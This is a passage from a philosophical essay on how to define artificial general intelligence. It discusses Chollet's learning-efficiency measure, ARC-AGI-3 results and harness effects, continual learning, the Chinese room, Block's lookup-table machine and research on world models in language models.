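Realists can reply that the choice of weights matters less when abilities correlate. Suppose one tester gives common sense 80% of the weight and the other two tests in the first table 10% each, while another gives word problems 80% and the other two 10% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, the two testers' overall scores would correlate at only 0.26. With the correlations in the table, they correlate at 0.77. Krakauer cites direct evidence for people, from research in which independently designed sets of tests gave versions of *g* that correlated above 0.95. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that any single number must be arbitrary.

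This reply works only within a group whose abilities correlate. It supports ranking people against each other and, to a large extent, language models against each other. It gives much less support for ranking a model against a person, which most definitions of AGI require, because their strengths differ so much that the result can depend on how much weight each ability is given.

Pluralists also object to comparing very different creatures at all. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they have travelled. This works well in an empty landscape but badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path, by different methods, while a pluralist would say that "the same problem" is a description people impose from outside. But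 Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if any strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, as strict pluralism implies, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

AGI can be defined without deciding whether there is one general ability or many. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality, starting from a system's expected score over a distribution of tasks, without assuming that a hidden trait explains the scores. It gives the example of engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains robots for all three sports. Another looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", a list of numbers that would determine a robot's performance at every sport, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

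The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait. It doesn't rule out the list, since the robot's three scores would be one. The important question is how short the list can be. A single number that predicted every score would be the realist's general ability, at least as a summary, while needing one number per task would mean that nothing carries over from one task to another.

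An average score does not show how uneven a system's performance is. A system that scores 0.5 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also arrange tasks by difficulty and check where a system succeeds. On their measure, a general system handles almost everything up to some level of difficulty and little above it, while a specialised one has successes and failures scattered across the range. They tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, but those depend on who is doing it. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is a long job for a person but almost no work for a computer. Of the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, eight showed no tendency to do relatively worse on the tests where people did worse, or even tended to do relatively better on them. If tasks were arranged by their difficulty for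 people, such a model's failures would look scattered even if they followed a regular order of their own.

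## Learning very different tasks from accumulated experience

A machine with ten thousand professional skills but no ability to learn new ones would be very useful at first. It could keep accounts until the tax law changed and treat patients until a new disease appeared. But all its skills would have come from its builders, and none would help in a situation they had not foreseen. Some researchers therefore consider learning the essence of AGI.

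### Skill and how a system came by it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the fullest version of this view. He argues that developers can "buy" skill at almost any single task, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited practice. His example of practice is a table that stores a good response to every past situation and handles a new one by looking up the nearest match. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well using only this lookup.

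OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

Chollet, like Mitchell on the bar exam, warns against judging such programs as we would judge people. A strong human player must have learned chess, since nobody is born knowing it, but a chess program's skill came from the intelligence of its programmers. He compares the finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

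Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only one task done. He offers his definition of intelligence as a guide for research, not as the one true definition, which makes it an explication in Carnap's sense. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. That doubt is reasonable, because an old judge who learns slowly but decides difficult cases superbly would do badly on Chollet's measure, and most people would still call her intelligent.

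### Chollet's formula

Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much skill a system gains on new tasks from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over all the tasks in some chosen range, and allows for the different courses that training might take. The terms mean the following:

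- **Value** is how much the evaluator cares about the task.
- **Skill** is the level the system reaches after training.
- **Priors** are the share of the information in the task's shortest solution that the system already had before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed, on the same scale. If a slow learner has to see a fact five times, the fact counts five times.
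- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is missing both from the initial system and from the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. (Chollet's prose calls it the share these "explain", but his formula computes the share they leave out.)

The last term, generalisation difficulty, is zero if the simplest rule that fits the past examples also works on future ones. To see how a task can have some, suppose a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it gets the test point wrong, because that point is at −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the "false" one.

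Three imaginary systems reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1. The first two start out identical, but one learns slowly and needs to see everything five times. The third has the complete solution built in.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.11 |
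| Built-in solution | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner is about four times as intelligent as the slow one, and the machine with the built-in solution has no intelligence for this task, because it had nothing left to work out.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. They depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can find, and on the choice of reference machine, just as universal intelligence does. Chollet admits that measuring priors in full would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar ones. He also says that the values and the range of tasks are subjective, so his definition still depends on someone's choice of which tasks matter.

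The comparison behind the formula is easier to make. Each puzzle in Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch on about a thousand of these puzzles in an hour and a half. The network solved 44% of a public test set and did better than many large language models, which are trained on much of the internet, so it gained more skill from less experience. But it can only solve these puzzles, and Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test requires, so the generalisation difficulty was low.

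### When two tasks are vastly different

Tasks can look different but have the same structure. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Another game is noughts and crosses. If the numbers are arranged on the three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the first game becomes the second, so a machine that had learned both would have learned the same task in two forms.

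Tasks that look alike can also be very different for the learner. Chollet cites research in which people had to find the shortest round trip through a set of points on a map. When there were few points, they found routes nearly as short as possible. When asked for the longest trip instead, they did worse than a computer would by following one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest point next.

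A better measure of how different two tasks are is how much the solution to one helps with the other. Chollet defines the difficulty of going from one task to another as the share of the second task's shortest solution that the first task's solution does not supply. This difficulty depends on which task comes first. Suppose the shortest program for one game is 400 bits long, and the shortest program for a second game is 1,000 bits long and contains all of the first. Going from the first game to the second then has a difficulty of 0.6, while going from the second to the first has a difficulty of about 0.

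The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark made of small games, used a rough version of this idea to keep their games distinct. They asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If it could, the games were probably too similar. This test catches only near-copies. For example, two games with 1,000-line solutions that shared 800 lines would need a joint program of 800 + 200 + 200 = 1,200 lines, which is 40% shorter than 2,000, so they would count as distinct.

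Shared structure also leaves out what the learner has met before. Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to its developer as well. An engineer who studies a type of IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it has made a system that can answer puzzles it has never seen, but the engineer had already done the generalising. With this in mind, he grades generalisation as follows:

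| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that are fully known in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one wide field | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks in many fields, sharing only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

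"Vastly different" is best understood as the last grade. Two tasks are vastly different for a learner if almost nothing the learner or its developer already knows provides the solution to the second task.

That definition is clear enough, but it is hard to apply to a system trained on much of the internet, because outsiders can't tell what the system has seen. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original online for years. It is unknown how much their writing contributed to the model's solution.

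Developers may also practise for a test without seeing it. In ARC puzzles, each colour has a fixed number, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its instructions did not mention ARC or the numbering, yet the model matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also described how a company could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times.

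Test designers usually keep their questions secret so that systems can't memorise the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report the best scores only on sets of puzzles that they keep private or nearly so. However, these puzzles will still be familiar to a system that has trained on a million similar ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and tests learning by exploration. It has 135 games, 110 of them private, each shown as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to work them out by making moves and seeing what changes. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, so that players need only knowledge that people are thought to be born with, such as that objects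 persist and that some of them pursue goals.

Players score higher by using fewer moves. The score for a level is the human baseline's number of moves divided by the player's, squared. It is capped slightly above the human level. If the baseline is 10 moves, a player who takes 20 earns (10/20)² = 25%, and one who takes 100 earns 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player who finishes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

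The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The designers dropped games that did not meet this threshold. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

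When the benchmark appeared, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, gives GPT-5.5 0.43%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the "harness", the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness keeps whatever notes the model chooses to write for itself. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here:

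| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model was the same in both columns, so the gap is due to what it could remember. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The then-official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

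Preserving the model's reasoning may not fully explain the adapter's benefit. Astra gained more from the adapter with reasoning switched off (61.5 percentage points) than at maximum effort (35.9 points). With reasoning off, there was little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the long record of the game. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the adapter without reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

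ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, as it did in July in a response to OpenAI reported by The Decoder. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first reason is good, but the second is less convincing because nobody would test whether a person can learn a game by wiping their thoughts after every move. Results with the adapter are better evidence of whether Astra can learn.

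This would not be true of every harness. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. That harness included some of what its designers had learned about particular games. OpenAI's adapter uses general settings that the company also uses in its products, and gives no hints about any game.

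Astra also learned efficiently. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead over machines in this kind of efficiency. But the measure counts only moves as experience and leaves out thinking. People still cost much less per game. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

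The best later models have scored about as well. ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. The order changes under the standard harness, where *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and real life often has none of these. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also repeats the warning and adds that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

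This approach is sound, although it could look like moving the goalposts. A system that fails at something most people learn easily falls short of the definition, but one that passes has shown only that it can learn things of that kind. ARC Prize admits that it is chasing a moving target, and its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar small world faster than most people, but much weaker evidence that one can learn a trade.

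### What counts as experience

Definitions that mention "learning from experience" seldom specify whose experience it has to be, or how long its effects have to last.

Language models learn mostly from records of people's lives. People also learn from books, but from far fewer of them. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Bach's description restates Chollet's idea but sets a threshold that no human meets.

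Chollet's formula gives different answers depending on whether this reading is classified as experience or as part of the priors, and the formula does not determine which is right. If it is experience, every repetition during training counts against the model. If it is part of the priors, the repetitions no longer matter, because priors can never exceed 1. Many tasks also become less difficult, because the model starts out knowing more of the solution. The same problem applies to humans in a milder form, since evolution supplied some of what a baby knows.

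Models can also learn within a session. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games by testing guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files that it can consult later. The system does not train its network on the test games, but it still scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card without internet access. By ordinary standards it learned the games, because by the end it could do things that it couldn't do at the start.

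Learning that makes a lasting change to a system after its release is the most demanding kind. "Continual learning" means continuing to acquire skills through use without losing the old ones. This is hard for neural networks. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two, and it rapidly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

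Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, treated continual learning as central to defining AGI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He said that "a human being is not an AGI", meaning that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for it by learning throughout life. He thought the success of training on text had led people to imagine AGI as a finished mind that already knows how to do every job. He pictured something closer to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little and is eager to be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor.

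Sutskever was rejecting a definition of AGI based on what a system can do on the day of its release, which every human being would fail. His remark sounds like LeCun's claim that people are specialists, but he was not denying that people can learn almost any job.

In late 2026, leading systems mostly avoid the problem of continual learning by keeping records. OpenAI says that its products retain a model's reasoning as part of the conversation and summarise it when it grows too long. In the paper that won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize's research track, a model had a complete history of what it had seen and done, and could search that history with code. Some systems do adjust their networks while taking a test. This "test-time training" produced the best scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions, but adjusting a network to a set of puzzles is very different from learning on the job for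 years.

Whether records are enough is partly a matter of definition. Someone who hires an assistant cares whether it works better in its second month than in its first, not whether the improvement is in its network or its files. Good notes might be enough for bookkeeping, but they are less likely to work for skills that people can't put into words. A violin student who wrote down everything the teacher said and reread it before each lesson would still have to practise. A definition of AGI that requires learning should therefore specify which kinds of skill must improve and how long the improvement must last, but leave the mechanism open.

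### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang, one of the founders of AGI research, has long defined intelligence by how a system works instead of how well it performs. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes it as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means that the system has limited computing power, new problems can arrive at any moment and must be solved in time, and there are no restrictions on what it may encounter.

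Wang's definition excludes the ideal agent AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, and a program that sorts lists perfectly but never adapts. It sets no minimum level of achievement, so a modest system that learned with limited resources would be intelligent even if, like a baby, it was not yet good at anything. The definition therefore identifies a subject for research more clearly than the point at which AGI arrives.

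In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett also understands intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, but he defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. It would need its own motives and an understanding of cause and effect, and it would have to balance gathering knowledge against using what it already has.

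Science is a good model for open-ended learning because scientists work on questions nobody can answer yet, so they cannot have learned the answers from existing texts. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a small-scale version of this, and Frieder's system even keeps a list of refuted hypotheses. But a scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking, while in the games the goal is fixed in advance, since each has only one way to win. Bennett's standard also does not specify which kind of scientist it means. A good field botanist and a good particle physicist adapt to very different things, and neither could easily do the other's job.

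### Whether learning human-like cognition is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no machine with realistic computing resources will acquire human-like cognition by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. Her method has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only has to do noticeably better than choosing responses at random.

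The proof is by reduction. It shows that if a fast method always found such a program, people could adapt it to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that. A method counts as fast here if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's task is intractable, so the computation required soon becomes impossible as situations grow longer and more complicated. They infer that the AI systems of the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that resemble human minds superficially.

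Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns designed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be far easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factorise every large number, but a 1 followed by a hundred zeros is easy to factorise.

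Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the built-in preferences of real learning systems, which may happen to suit human data.

Guerzhoy is right, and his objection resembles the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, which also loses its force once problems share some structure. The success of language models does not strictly refute van Rooij and colleagues, since their theorem is about how the required computation grows, and no single system can contradict that. But it suggests that human language, at least, is one of the easier patterns to learn. Children's learning suggests this too, since they become human-like from a limited number of examples, with evolution's help.

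Even if van Rooij and colleagues' proof were correct, it would show only that learning human-like cognition from data is infeasible, like building a perpetual motion machine. It would not show that the idea of AGI contradicts itself, as the idea of a computer that answers every question correctly does. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, in which case a machine could have it in principle. Their argument is only about learning it from data, and most definitions of AGI do not specify how a system must acquire its abilities. Wang's and Chollet's definitions do require learning, but neither requires a system to learn human-like cognition from examples.

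## Whether the definition should require understanding

Descriptions of AGI often require it to understand many different tasks, as well as perform and learn them. Whether requiring understanding adds anything depends on what "understand" means, and people use the word in at least four senses. A computer that answers questions about hamburgers can illustrate the differences.

- **Reliable use of information.** It answers correctly and can act on what it reads.
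- **A working model.** It has some internal representation of how restaurants work, and can draw conclusions from it that nobody supplied. If the kitchen runs out of buns, it can work out which dishes the waiter should stop offering.
- **Grasp of meaning.** Its word "hamburger" is about hamburgers, and is not just a mark that tends to appear near "bun".
- **Conscious comprehension.** It experiences understanding, as a person does when a difficult sentence suddenly makes sense.

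Behaviour can show whether a system uses information reliably. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework for testing this, in which the questions, answers and explanations vary with the kind of understanding being tested. Questions about unfamiliar situations can provide evidence that a system has a working model, though a system with a large enough store of answers could answer them without one. Philosophers disagree about whether any behaviour could prove a grasp of meaning. Behaviour cannot prove conscious comprehension if a being could act exactly like a person and experience nothing, which many philosophers think is conceivable.

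### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He compares their shapes with the rules and passes other symbols back. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are questions about a story, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

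1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The most common reply is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still would not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

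The philosopher David Cole thinks this would put two minds in one head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's own. Supporters of strong AI can therefore change the first premise to say that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, which need not be the mind of the person carrying out the steps. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't count against that version. This reply shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't prove that anyone in the room understands Chinese.

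Another reply puts the computer in a robot, so that cameras and arms connect its symbols to real hamburgers. Searle objected that the man would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor responded that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between the symbols and the world, but that other kinds might work.

Other critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man running it with water pipes and valves, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his argument now depends on the intuition that plumbing cannot understand anything, rather than on what the man knows. Intuitions about such a huge and unfamiliar system may be wrong.

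Searle also argued more generally that programs work only on the form of symbols, that minds have thoughts about things, and that form alone cannot produce meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this argument by observing that a recipe is also purely formal, and form alone cannot make anything crumbly, yet following a recipe can produce a crumbly cake. Running a program, like baking a cake, is a physical process. Searle could answer that computers are made from the wrong ingredients, but he did not know which ingredients were necessary, and he called it an empirical question whether other chemistry could produce thought.

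Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so even if the argument succeeds, it sets no limit on what a machine can do. The room could also learn, since the rules could have the man inside write new rules in a notebook. A machine could therefore satisfy every definition of AGI based on skill or learning and still not understand anything in Searle's sense.

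### A machine that answers from a stored table

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagined a machine that could hold a conversation but could not learn. Since only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, a large team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what a particular person would say. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line.

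Block argued as follows:

1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything a judge types during the hour.
2. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.
3. Therefore the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its responses.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark would save space, but if the judge types half the sentences, the table still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

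Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a claim about what intelligence *is* should hold in every conceivable case. His reply works against a strict definition but is less effective against an explication, which people can adopt because it is useful for the machines they actually meet. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot make a similar point about Turing. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that did well in his game in the actual world would be thinking.

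The computer scientist Drew McDermott challenged the comparison with a toaster in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance and storing them. McDermott argued that a computer could produce Block's table in this way from a program that modelled a human mind, and that anyone who thought the original program had mental states should say the same of the table. This makes Block's second premise less obvious, though one could answer that all the thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows this.

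The case is clearer for learning. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules and starts to play. The machine plays well and seems to have learned the game, but its programmers had already listed every possible explanation in a table, including this one, with the moves to make after each. Only the machine's place in the table changes during the conversation. It would get no credit on Chollet's measure, since the whole solution was built in.

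A conversation test of fixed length cannot, by itself, distinguish learning from storage. McDermott notes that this argument depends on the time limit, since a simple table of stored answers would not be enough without one. A longer test only requires a bigger table, and Block adds that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. To rule out storage in principle, testers need to know something about how the machine produces its answers.

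### Whether language models have working models

Real systems can also pass tests in unexpected ways. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a system reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. An early language model called BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" often gave away the right answer. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

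In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer thought human understanding depended on compact mental models of causes, such as Newton's account of gravity. They also considered the possibility that machines using enormous numbers of statistical patterns have a different kind of understanding.

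Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's example in an experiment. They trained a neural network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict planets' paths, even in solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could predict orbits too, but Newton's laws also explained the forces behind them. The researchers therefore trained the network further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and checked what forces it predicted elsewhere. The predictions were poor. The formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed depending on which data the researchers used.

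Similarly, networks trained on the board game Othello tended to rely on which moves were legal, instead of on the full position, when they learned new tasks. These results show that a system can predict very well without having the model that a scientist would use. They do not show that language models lack working models, because the networks tested were specialised.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, obtained a more favourable result with language models. They used a program to generate short stories in which characters move objects around, then asked where one object ended up. The accuracy of 48 people on open questions fell from 87% for one object in one place to 65% for three objects moving among three places. Two language models with about 70 billion parameters (adjustable values) stayed close to perfect at every level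 of difficulty. The models also handled stories that used invented words for the objects, so they were not just guessing where familiar things usually go.

However, correct answers do not show what happens inside a model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model contains a world model only if researchers can read a relevant fact about the world from its internal activity and that activity helps cause its predictions. Researchers test the second condition by altering the activity and checking whether the predictions change. Without that condition, the definition would include models in which the fact is present but has no effect on what they do.

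This seems to happen in practice. In February 2026, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reported that models with publicly available parameters could pick up a structure from their input text and represent it internally, but had trouble using it. The paper called these representations "largely inert". In September, *Few-Shot Demonstrations* found that a few worked examples could get models to use such representations in tasks that required inferring an arrangement from the text and then applying a rule to it, such as moving two steps in one direction.

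Experiments can therefore investigate whether a system has a working model, and the answer may depend on the subject and even on the wording of the request. Having a working model is also closely connected to generalisation. The orbit network's failure to learn Newton's law mattered because the network failed at a new task, so a definition that already requires success on very different new tasks covers much of what people want from a working model.

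### Evidence of intelligence and intelligence itself

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects to using behaviour as proof of intelligence at all. He was responding to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Feser separates what intelligence is from how to detect it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is also yellow and metallic. Feser thinks a list of cognitive tasks has the same flaw, since something that only simulates intelligence could perform them. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

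Feser's objection is a good one against anyone who wants a real definition of intelligence but offers only a list of its usual signs. It does not affect a stipulated definition of AGI as a machine that can do certain tasks. Under that definition, a machine is an AGI because it can do the tasks, and Feser's objection applies only to the word "intelligence" in the name.

Feser also compares AI to stage magic. However impressive a magician's tricks become, they are not real magic, because they rely on ordinary methods such as sleight of hand. In the same way, he argues, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, so better programs can only be better simulations. But as the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in reply to Searle, neurons also respond to chemicals and electrical signals, not to meanings. Anyone who thinks this rules out understanding in computers has to explain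 why it does not rule it out in brains. The comparison with gold also fails here, because chemists have tests that distinguish gold from pyrite. One of Feser's readers asked whether there was anything specific he thought computers would never be able to do.

In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and his colleagues argue that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. Searle had dismissed an earlier version of this reply, saying that the issue was what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his answer was too short. If intelligent aliens spoke our language, most people would not need to examine their brains before deciding that they understood it.

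The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better answer in a comment on the Daily Nous article. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so we have good reason to think that they produce their answers as we do. That reason doesn't apply to computers, which we know work differently. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations.

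Maudlin is right that behaviour is not the only evidence of whether a machine understands. But if knowing how a system works can count against the view that it understands, then finding a working model inside it should count in favour, though this would not prove that the system was conscious.

What a definition of AGI should require depends on how much checking people are willing to do. If understanding just means using information reliably, requiring it adds nothing to a definition that already requires good performance. Requiring understanding in the sense of a working model of the subject gives some protection against systems that rely on stored answers, but to check for such a model, testers need either truly new problems or access to the system's internal activity.

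A definition of AGI could require a grasp of meaning or conscious comprehension and still be clear enough. The requirement involves no contradiction, and Searle himself thought that an artificial machine with the right physical powers could think. But two machines could then have exactly the same abilities, including the ability to learn, while only one was an AGI, and there is no agreed way to tell which. People would have equal reason to worry about losing their jobs to either machine. Anyone worried about mistreating the machines would need to know whether either was conscious, but could ask that without using the term AGI.

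## Human performance as the threshold

Most definitions of AGI ignore consciousness and compare what a machine can do with what people can do. Anyone who uses the term "human-level" has to choose which people, which tasks, which tools and how much time the comparison involves, but few definitions specify all four.

### Which person, with which tools

Most of the world's adults can't translate from Finnish at all, so a machine that recognised a few Finnish words would beat the median person. Beating the median professional translator is much harder.

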